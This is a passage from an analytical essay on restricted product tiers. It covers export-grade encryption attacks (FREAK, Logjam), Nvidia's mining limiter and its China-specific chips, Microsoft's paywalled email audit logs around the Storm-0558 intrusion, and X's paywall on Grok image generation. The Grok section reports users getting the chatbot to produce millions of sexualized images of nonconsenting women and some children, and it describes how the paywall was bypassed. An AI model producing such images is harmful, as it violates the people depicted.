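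### FREAK and Logjam

Many website operators left the weak encryption modes switched on after the export rules no longer required them, often because that was the default or so that old browsers could connect. In 2015 researchers discovered two ways to force modern browsers to use the weak modes.

Both attacks targeted the keys that a browser and a website use to agree on the secret key for a session. These keys have to be much longer than the session key to be safe, because an attacker can break them by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every possibility. The export rules had limited them to 512 bits, which was far too short by 2015.

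A team that included researchers from Microsoft and the French institute Inria announced the first attack, FREAK, in March 2015. The attacker had to control part of the network between the browser and the website, such as a café's Wi-Fi. When the browser opened a connection, the attacker altered its message to request export-grade encryption. A website that still supported this mode sent back a 512-bit key. Safari and several other browsers accepted this key because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power, and read or change the traffic. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they restarted, so breaking it once could expose many visitors.

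More than a third of websites with trusted certificates still accepted the weak mode. They included the public website of the National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency that had most wanted weak encryption abroad.

An overlapping group of researchers announced Logjam that May. It exploited a flaw in the encryption protocol, so a browser could be vulnerable without having a bug. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. They estimated that this would work against 7 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

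The damage from both flaws came from the weak encryption modes, and it reached people with current browsers, including Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to affect. SGC certificates did not cause either flaw. At most, they made it seem responsible to keep supporting very old browsers.

### Why nobody cleaned up

The government lifted the export restriction while VeriSign was earning a premium from it, so VeriSign's profits did not keep the restriction in place. The premium outlasted the restriction, partly because buyers could not easily tell whether they still needed the product. An AI company that sells safety tiers is in a stronger position than VeriSign was, because it decides both the price of the unrestricted version and how long the restriction lasts.

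The weak modes probably survived because removing old code takes effort and can break something, while leaving it alone seems harmless. Profit doesn't explain their survival, since website operators earned nothing from them. The Firefox developers had this argument over the built-in list of authorities that could switch on strong encryption. One of them, Nelson Bolyard, said that deleting the marks from the list would not affect any recent browser, and asked, "What would the motive be for writing a patch that has no effect?" Markham wanted them gone anyway, so that sellers could no longer suggest that the technology mattered. Bolyard was right that this leftover was harmless, but the same reasoning left export-grade encryption running on servers until 2015.

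In 1999, Cook hoped that the special certificates would be temporary. Each one expired after a year, but the export rules set no end date for the weak encryption modes those rules had created, and no date by which sellers had to stop charging for certificates that unlocked strong encryption. The more expensive product has outlasted SGC. Enom's *2026 SSL Certificate Price Changes* (2026) lists Secure Site at $345 and Secure Site Pro at $775. DigiCert, which took over the business from Symantec, now promotes the Pro version for features such as log monitoring and vulnerability assessment.

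## Nvidia's restricted chips: mining limits and export limits

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Gamers buy them to draw images, and AI companies buy much more expensive ones to train and run models. Nvidia has sold restricted versions of both. In 2021 it limited how fast its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, saying it wanted to keep them for gamers. From 2022 it built weaker AI chips for China because the US government had restricted exports of the stronger ones, much as it had once restricted exports of encryption.

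### How the mining limiter worked

Miners of Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, used graphics cards to guess answers to mathematical puzzles, and the faster they guessed, the more coins they earned. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) put the earnings of Nvidia's RTX 3090 card at about $15 a day and described miners buying cards by the pallet, sometimes before they reached shops. The consultancy Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators took a quarter of the cards shipped in the first three months of 2021, or about 700,000 (Tom's Hardware, *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021*, 2021).

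Nvidia announced its response in February 2021, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). It would limit a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, to about half its normal speed when mining Ethereum. It would sell miners a separate line, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), that could not send video to a monitor.

The limiter worked a little like the classifiers that AI companies put in front of their models. The driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, slowed the card when it detected the pattern of work that Ethereum mining produces. Mining Ethereum fetches data from random places in memory almost constantly, which games don't do. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, had not seen the limiter slow any other program, so false positives were rare if they happened at all. According to Notebookcheck,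 the limiter cut the RTX 3060 from 45–50 million guesses a second to 25 million. Miners could not simply edit the driver, because the card checked each driver for Nvidia's digital signature.

In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, without the complete limiter. It withdrew the driver, saying it had included internal development code by mistake. But Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the company could not undo the error because people already had copies of the driver, which carried a genuine signature and had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

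From May, Nvidia shipped cards with new built-in software that rejected older drivers lacking the limiter. It also extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate". It left out the RTX 3090, whose $1,500 list price made it less attractive to miners. Some miners used a limited card's full capacity by mining a second cryptocurrency alongside Ethereum, and mining software later bypassed most or all of the limit. One miner quoted by Notebookcheck had about 20 of the limited cards.

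### What happened to prices and supply

The limited cards were still expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Galax's GeForce RTX 3060 LHR Hits the Market for Nearly $1,000* found one at $966 in South Korea, almost three times the US list price. The table compares average eBay prices for limited and unlimited cards in December 2021, from TechSpot (2021), and July 2022, from Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022). AMD, Nvidia's main rival, did not limit mining.

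| Card | Mining limiter | List price | December 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | yes | $330 | $747 | $365 |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | on cards made from May 2021 | $700 | $1,693 | $707 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | no | $1,500 | $2,882 | $1,043 |
| AMD RX 6800 XT | no | $650 | $1,435 | $637 |
| AMD RX 6600 XT | no | $380 | $664 | $273 |

In December 2021, Nvidia's limited cards were selling further above their list prices than AMD's, the opposite of what we would expect if the limiter had kept miners away. The comparison is rough, since gamers generally preferred Nvidia and many RTX 3080s on sale predated the limiter, so the limiter may have had some effect. But mining profits clearly mattered much more. HotHardware's *Glorious Downward-Trending GeForce RTX 30 And Radeon RX 6000 GPU Pricing* describes how both companies' prices fell from mid-May 2021, when China was cracking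 down on mining. Both collapsed in 2022, when mining stopped being profitable.

The mining cards sold poorly after a good start. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* (2022) gives revenue from the cards, called CMPs, as $550 million for the year to January 2022, about 2 percent of the company's total revenue, but only $24 million in the last quarter. The cards were not very good at mining. The fastest, the 90HX, made 86 million guesses a second on 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 without the limiter made 98 million on 224 watts. TechRadar's *Gigabyte Nvidia CMP 30HX for sale online* reported the slowest model, the 30HX, listed at about $720 in April 2021, although it mined no faster than an RTX 3060 with the limiter on.

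### Two products with different parts missing

Nvidia restricted both its gaming cards, which mined slowly, and its mining cards, which were useless for games. In the usual damaged-good scheme, the seller restricts only the cheaper version.

Because CMPs had no monitor connection, miners could not resell them to gamers. After a cryptocurrency crash in 2018, miners had sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. Smith and Cutress also pointed out that a separate mining line let Nvidia charge miners whatever they would pay without disturbing the gaming market. They thought some CMPs might use chips with faulty video circuits, which would have saved Nvidia money, as salvaging 486 chips had for Intel.

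Nvidia had commercial reasons for both restrictions, but it was probably also sincere about wanting gamers to get cards. With supply so short, it could have raised its list prices toward what miners were paying, but it didn't, and resellers took at least part of the difference. Favoring gamers also made business sense, because gamers buy cards year after year, while miners stop buying when the coin price falls. Nvidia never claimed that mining was dangerous.

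Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, and about a month later Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) measured a jump from 75 million to 103 million guesses a second on one card. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) called the removal a last attempt to clear old stock. PC Gamer doubted this because few miners were left to buy the stock, which seems right. Nvidia had little to gain by keeping the limiter longer, since its mining cards had almost stopped selling. VeriSign, by contrast, had kept charging for its special certificates long after most buyers stopped needing them.

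### The A800 and H800

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), restricted exports of advanced AI chips to keep them from China's military and surveillance agencies. One test was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes a second and says the agency would normally refuse a license for China.

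The other test was processing power. The government scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the threshold of 4,800. A chip needed a license only if it reached both thresholds.

Nvidia could therefore comply by cutting either figure, and it cut the link speed. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and the H800 was a version of the newer H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* noted that the rules never limited the performance of the individual processors sold to Chinese companies.

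Slow links matter most in training a large model, because thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging results. Software can hide some of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and designed its training software around the slower links.

Nvidia could not legally sell the full chip to its Chinese customers without a license it was unlikely to get, so, unlike IBM with the LaserPrinter E, it did not need to steer buyers away from the reduced version. It had no reason to make the reduced chip any worse than the rules required, because better performance made it easier to sell.

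According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Bureau of Industry and Security believed Nvidia's modified chips could still "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test, according to its summary of the new rule. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) lists the new thresholds as a processing score of 4,800, or a score of 1,600 combined with a "performance density" of 5.92, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Export Compliance Daily reported that the Bureau added the density measure to stop companies from buying many small chips that together equaled a restricted one. The A800 and H800 both scored above 4,800, so they now needed a license.

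### The H20

Nvidia then designed the H20, and this time cut processing power. The H20 scores 2,368, with a density of about 2.9. Those figures also put it just below a second set of thresholds, starting at a score of 2,400, for chips that companies had to report to the government before exporting.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
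| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing score, but its memory is faster. This makes it poor for training but quite good at running finished models. A language model has to read its parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it writes, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

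Nvidia did not publish separate sales figures for the A800 and H800. Its total revenue from China and Hong Kong, which also includes gaming cards, was $10.3 billion in the year to January 2024 and $17.1 billion in the year after. The H20 alone brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025. That month the US government began requiring a license for the H20 too, citing the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments.

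### The government's share of the revenue

The government reversed its position on the H20 in July 2025, after what Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August it announced it would take 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China, and the same share from a comparable AMD chip. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. If sales had matched those in the quarter that ended in April, the 15 percent share would have been $690 million. But China discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which left little revenue to share.

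In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The H200 is a full-performance chip, with a processing score more than six times the H20's and far above the threshold the government set in 2023.

Lawyers and members of Congress raised two main objections to the 15 percent deal. First, the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services exporters used, and a percentage of revenue likewise depends on the value of sales. Second, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government from charging fees for considering a license application.

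The administration could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay. That argument is weak if Nvidia could not get a license any other way, but a court might never have to decide, because Nvidia had the clearest standing to sue and wanted the licenses. The White House said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out whether the deal was legal and how it would operate. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no rule requiring the payment and that the arrangement might expose it to lawsuits.

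For the H200, the government found a safer legal route. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, and the new export rules require independent testing in the United States before the chips go to China. The government can therefore tax them as imports, which the Constitution allows. A critic could still call this an export tax in effect, since the tariff exempts most chips that stay in the United States.

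By late 2026 the government had collected very little. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export-control agency, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). More Chinese buyers had licenses by then (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026), but China was holding back imports. In August it loosened its block enough for ByteDance and Tencent to take their first deliveries. James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity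 to run them.

Nvidia expected no data center revenue from China even after those deliveries (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In November, it forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter, excluding China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

### Who gained from each restriction

Nvidia decided to limit mining on its gaming cards, wrote the software that did it, and sold miners CMP cards as the alternative. It gained some revenue from CMP sales and some protection from competition with used cards. Any benefit to gamers is hard to see in the price figures.

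Under the export limits, Nvidia chose only how to comply. It would have earned more without controls, but the reduced chips let it keep selling in a market that a complete ban would have closed. Chinese chipmakers gained customers as the controls tightened and, according to James, had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. Until 2025 the US government earned nothing directly from the restriction, which made its security explanation easier to believe.

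### Can a regulator that takes a share judge the risk?

The revenue share gave the government a financial reason to approve sales, especially of better chips, which sell for more. An AI company that charges extra for an unrestricted model has the opposite incentive, because it would lose that extra revenue if it lifted the restriction for everyone. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned in August 2025 against setting a precedent that would encourage the government to license technology that improves China's AI.

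The administration replied that it had already dealt with the security question. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said selling it raised no national security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Trump said the H200 sales would protect national security and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not part of the deal. The January rules also required exporters to show that the sales would not cause shortages in the United States, and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

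A government can reasonably and honestly believe that selling older chips slows the growth of Chinese competitors. But the H20 was the same chip in August 2025 as in April, when the government called it a supercomputer risk. Lutnick also linked the July reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so other interests were part of the decision before anyone announced a revenue share.

The payment is hard to justify on security grounds. Giving the Treasury 15 percent would not make a dangerous chip safer, and the government had no security reason to withhold the license if the H20 was safe to export. It is also hard to defend the payment as the kind of tax economists sometimes support to discourage a harmful activity, because such a tax should match the harm, and Trump described settling the percentage by haggling.

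The money is probably too small to explain the policy by itself. Even $690 million a quarter would be less than 0.05 percent of federal spending, and it would go to the Treasury rather than to the officials who review licenses. Those officials may have faced more direct pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. He may have been carrying out the president's trade policy, whether or not he was thinking of the 25 percent.

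## Microsoft's security logs: protection sold as a premium feature

Earlier sellers made their cheaper versions slower or less capable. Microsoft's cheaper business licenses also left customers less safe, because they lacked a log that could reveal an intruder reading an organization's email. Microsoft charged extra for this log until 2023. That year, a hacking group called Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organizations, and a customer that had paid for the log noticed the intrusion.

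### What the cheaper licenses left out

An audit log records what people and programs do in a computer system, such as signing in or deleting a file, and when. It can help a customer notice an intruder and work out what the intruder saw, but it can't keep intruders out. Microsoft warns that an organization may face fines if it can't prove that sensitive information in its email stayed private.

The record is called MailItemsAccessed. It gains an entry whenever somebody opens a message in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, and each entry identifies the program they used. Petri, a website for IT administrators, described how Microsoft announced the record, failed to deliver it when customers expected it, and then included it in a new audit feature.

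Microsoft sells its office software and email at several levels, including E3 and the more expensive E5, with government versions called G3 and G5. Only E5 and G5 came with the email record. Foley (2023), in *Microsoft's latest email hack*, put the list prices at $36 per user per month for E3 and $57 for E5. For an organization with 1,000 employees, the difference was $252,000 a year before discounts. About 12 percent of Microsoft's base had E5 in the year to June 2022.

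E5 included many other features, so the $21 gap overstates the price of the record. Microsoft explained in its written answers to Congress, *Questions for Brad Smith* (2021), that G3 customers could buy a smaller add-on, though even the smallest included other features. The answers also show that the two levels of logging differed little. The basic level covered more than 400 kinds of event and kept records for 90 days. For government customers, the advanced level added two more kinds, for opening and sending email, and kept the most important records for a year.

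### How the State Department caught Storm-0558

When somebody signs in to their email, Microsoft issues a token, a digitally signed piece of data that the mail servers accept as proof of identity. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and used it to forge tokens. These should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the hackers open business and government mailboxes without passwords.

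The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, which investigated major incidents for the US Department of Homeland Security, linked Storm-0558 to China. It dated the intrusion to May 2023 and counted 503 personal accounts as victims in addition to the 22 organizations. The hackers read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

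The State Department had G5 licenses and three years of experience investigating unusual access to its mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used the email record to flag such access. Staff saw the first anomalies on June 15, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft. On June 24 Microsoft invalidated the stolen key.

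The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion, according to CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log.

The Commerce Department had no G5 licenses. The hackers first reached its data on June 6, and Microsoft told the department 17 days later, on June 23. The State Department told the FBI that the hackers had been in its mailboxes since June 13, which would mean it noticed within two days. That date was an early estimate and may also be wrong, since Microsoft's first date for the Commerce break-in was about two weeks too late.

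Microsoft then turned on the better logging for Commerce, but it could not provide records of earlier activity because it had never collected them. British victims had the same gap in their records, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check Microsoft's account of when the hackers had been active.

### What the Board blamed

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and mostly blamed Microsoft's own security. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a large outage, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. Its servers also accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google, by contrast, had rebuilt its system to check tokens, wherever possible, against a database of the ones it had issued.

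Customers on E5 and G5 were therefore paying Microsoft for a chance to detect failures in Microsoft's own systems. After an earlier hacking campaign, the security researcher Marc Maiffret complained that the company was "selling you the disease and the cure" (KSTP's *SolarWinds hacking campaign puts Microsoft in the hot seat* (2021)). That description fits Storm-0558 well, though it is a little unfair in general, since many intrusions start with a customer's weak password.

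The Board noted that some other cloud companies also charged extra for detailed logs, and wrote that "this course of business should stop". It recommended that providers record all access to customers' business data, including access by the providers themselves, and keep the records for at least six months at no extra charge.

It also acknowledged that the record alone was not enough. The record was so large that few organizations analyzed it in detail, and smaller ones would struggle to. Even if every victim had held a G5 license, most might still have missed the intrusion, but they could have used the record afterward to find out what the hackers had read.

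### How the record became standard

The dispute over charging for logs began with the SolarWinds campaign, which became public in December 2020. Russian intelligence had broken into at least nine US agencies and about 100 companies, often reading email on Microsoft's services. CISA warned in January 2021 that the limited logs in Microsoft's cheaper plans could make it hard to trace the intruders. At a hearing that February, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether logging was a profit center or a service sold at cost. According to Nextgov's *Hearing on Hack Prompts Call for Review of Government's Cloud Procurement* (2021), Smith replied that "we are a for profit company" and that everything it did outside philanthropy was meant to generate a return.

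In April 2021 Microsoft offered federal agencies that used its government cloud a free year of the advanced logs. Langevin welcomed the offer but said it only "buys us a year". In November 2022 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, again urged companies like Microsoft to stop selling basic security features as add-ons (Nextgov's *CISA Director* (2022)). Langevin was right to worry, since the Commerce Department lacked the logs when Storm-0558 attacked two years after Microsoft's offer.

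On July 12, 2023, after the new intrusion, CISA and the FBI urged operators of critical infrastructure to turn on the premium logs, in effect advising them to buy a more expensive license from the company whose systems had failed. A week later, Microsoft announced that it would give standard-level customers the email record and more than 30 other log types. Easterly said the two sides had worked on this for over a year. Vasu Jakkal, a Microsoft vice president, also said the change was already planned and that the intrusion had sped it up (TechRadar's *Microsoft is making some cloud security tools free following recent major hacks*).

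The rollout started in September 2023, but federal agencies outside a pilot group had to wait until February 2024. That same month, *MailItemsAccessed Woes* (Hudak, 2024), a guide for investigators, still described the email record as available only at the premium level.

### What still costs extra

Microsoft now includes the email record in its standard logs, and NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025) describes it as available from E3 upward. Longer storage is the main thing customers still have to pay for.

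| | Standard, early 2023 | Standard now | Premium now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of email access | no | yes | yes |
| Default storage of email records | 90 days | 180 days | one year |
| Storage for up to ten years | no | no | with another add-on |

Microsoft says premium customers can also set their own storage periods, see a few extra details in some records, and export their logs about twice as fast. Customers without a full E5 license can get the longer storage through the Purview Suite, which Microsoft lists at $12 per user per month.

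Six months of records would have covered the 2023 intrusion, but not a longer one. Microsoft suspected that Storm-0558 stole the key in a 2021 break-in at the company. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2023), said customers were being told to check logs going back to April 2021. By then, E3 customers could look back only to June 2023, and E5 customers to September 2022. Federal agencies must keep these logs searchable for at least a year, so those on the standard level have to export and store them elsewhere.

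Microsoft has continued to move some protections down to cheaper licenses while adding others to its top tier. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that the cheaper E3 license would gain better email security. In 2026, the top-tier E5 license gained Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff that Microsoft had sold separately (Windows Latest, *Microsoft 365 for business is getting a price hike for enterprises*, 2026).

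### Microsoft's reasons for charging

At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Smith was asked why Microsoft had expanded access only after the intrusion. He said the company had focused on "the real costs with keeping and retaining logs" and that he wished it had moved faster (Axios' *Microsoft takes its apology tour around Washington* (2024)). Microsoft had also argued that customers differ in how long they want to keep logs and where. In 2021 it gave them three options: download the records, keep them with another security company, or pay Microsoft to store them longer.

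Storing a record of every email a large organization opens costs money, which is a good reason to charge more for ten years of records than for six months. But it is a weaker reason to leave those records out of the basic tier, where Microsoft already stored hundreds of other kinds of event for 90 days and let customers export them. Microsoft could have done the same with email records and charged only for longer storage, which is close to what it does now.

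The 2023 change is further evidence against the cost explanation. Microsoft added more than 30 types of log and doubled the storage period without a separate charge, and it probably wouldn't have done both if the expense were prohibitive. But the slow rollout suggests that the work was substantial, and a company under political pressure may accept a cost it would otherwise avoid. Microsoft also raised many prices in July 2026, but it added so many features that an outsider can't tell whether the logs contributed to the increases.

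There is better evidence of a commercial motive. Microsoft raised the price of E3 from $32 to $36 in 2022 but kept E5 at $57 to encourage more customers to buy E5, according to Directions on Microsoft. Foley cites a leaked report to Microsoft's board with a target of increasing the security and identity business to $50 billion by the 2025 financial year. This doesn't prove that Microsoft withheld the email record to sell E5, but the record gave security-conscious customers a reason to upgrade, and those customers often had money to spend.

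### Harm to people who didn't choose the license

An organization that buys a cheap license puts other people's information at risk as well as its own. Its mailboxes contain messages from customers, patients or foreign officials, who usually don't know which license it bought. Paying for protection can also help others. The State Department's alert led Microsoft to the other victims, most of whom only Microsoft could identify.

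Buyers have little reason to pay for these wider benefits. Suppose recording and storing email access costs $3 per user per year, saves the organization an average of $2 in losses, and saves other people $5. The record is worth having, since it prevents $7 of harm for $3. But the organization won't buy it even at cost, because it would spend $3 to save $2.

Price discrimination is therefore only part of the problem. Even if a regulator forced Microsoft to sell the logs at cost, too few organizations would buy them. Including them in every license avoids this, although customers may pay for them through a higher basic price. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, argued in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins* that charging more for necessary logs is "a recipe for inadequate visibility".

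Under this argument, Microsoft could still charge for some security products. A team of analysts, for example, costs far more per customer than a log, and some organizations need one much more than others. The case for including a protection is strongest when it is cheap to provide, much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, and customers can't make it themselves. The email record met the last condition because only Microsoft could see what happened on its servers.

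There is some encouraging evidence that the change has helped, but not much. In August 2024 a CISA official, Jeff Greene, told Cybersecurity Dive that the record had reached "a vastly larger set of customers" and that organizations were using the new logs to detect threats, but he gave no figures. CISA has since published a guide to using the logs, which should help organizations that lack the State Department's experience.

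## Grok's image tool: a paywall as a response to abuse

In January 2026, the social network X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. The limit was a response to users who had made Grok produce sexualized images on a huge scale. Many of the images were altered photos of women who had not consented, and some were of children.

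Grok has its own account on X. A user can reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posts the new image publicly in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that users previously had to find a tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else.

### From the first reports to the January limits

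When xAI added image editing to X in December 2025, it was free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Interest surged on December 31, after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put Grok's output at 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. They analyzed 525,000 of these images and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

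The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated just over three million sexualized images. Its random sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, so its total includes some that were legal or that the person pictured had agreed to. But the abuse was enormous. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh measured about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

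Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and set a deadline of January 9 (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On January 8 the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. By January 9, Grok was telling users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers".

The paywall applied only to public replies. TechSpot reported that people without a subscription could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the X app. Grok's separate app and website also stayed free. The change therefore did more to keep new images out of public threads than to stop people from making them.

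On January 14, X announced restrictions that applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers". Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The German broadcaster DW reported that X also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Image generation through Grok's account remained limited to subscribers, and xAI described this as a way to stop anonymous abuse. Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

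### The case for charging

X needed to act within days. Building and testing a filter that can recognize abusive edits takes time, but X could restrict the tool to subscribers almost at once. Most users don't pay, so far fewer people could make images in public threads. Subscribers have also given X a name and payment details, as Gilmour (2026) noted in *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users*. Those details could help the police find someone who broke the law, and the risk of being found might deter others.

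A fee can also make bans more effective, because a banned user has to spend at least a few dollars on a new subscription instead of opening another free account. This works only if X bans people quickly, since a user who pays $8 for a month and makes 34 abusive images before being banned has spent about 24 cents on each.

Critics doubted that tracing would work. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder told Nolan (2026) that people could easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that tracing helps only after somebody has made the image. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had turned into explicit images, said many of the accounts targeting her already had X's "verified" status. That status comes with a subscription, so the limit did not affect those accounts.

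Even accurate details are useless if nobody acts on them. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported fake nude images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity, but it had promptly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

### Was it "a premium service"?

The UK prime minister's office said the limit simply turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", and called it insulting to victims. A European Commission spokesperson told reporters, "Paid membership or unpaid membership, we don't want to see such images" (heise online's *British government on handling Musk's AI Grok*).

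This objection is right about sexualized images of real people. A safety tier makes sense when a dangerous ability also has legitimate users, as finding software flaws does. Nobody has a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photo, so X should not have kept that ability for any group of customers. The person in the photo could consent, but X can't tell from a user's subscription whether they did. The objection is weaker against limiting the tool as a whole, because most image editing is harmless. A paywall combined with a block on abusive edits could have been reasonable, and X announced that combination five days later.

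Some critics thought X mainly wanted the money. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the limit as an attempt to push people into subscribing, and Burgess reported in *X didn’t fix Grok’s ‘undressing’ problem* that Grok's refusal message linked to a $395-a-year subscription. The controversy may also have helped X's business in other ways. On January 6, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

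TechSpot's explanation, that X wanted a quick way to get the images out of public view, fits better than the idea that it mainly wanted to sell subscriptions or prevent abuse. A company with either aim would hardly have left a free editor in the same app. X then gave up some possible revenue on January 14, when it withdrew the most controversial edits from subscribers too.

After that, the paywall became harder to defend on safety grounds. It was useful as a second barrier if X's filters didn't work, but if they did, the images they allowed were mostly harmless and charging for them prevented little abuse. Charging still encouraged people to subscribe and saved X some computing.

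### What happened to the abusive images

Conger and colleagues report that the January 9 limit significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figures. Several groups measured the share of Grok's public images that were sexualized, using different definitions:

| Period | Source | What the source counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 25 – Jan 1 | AI Forensics | people in minimal clothing | about 50% |
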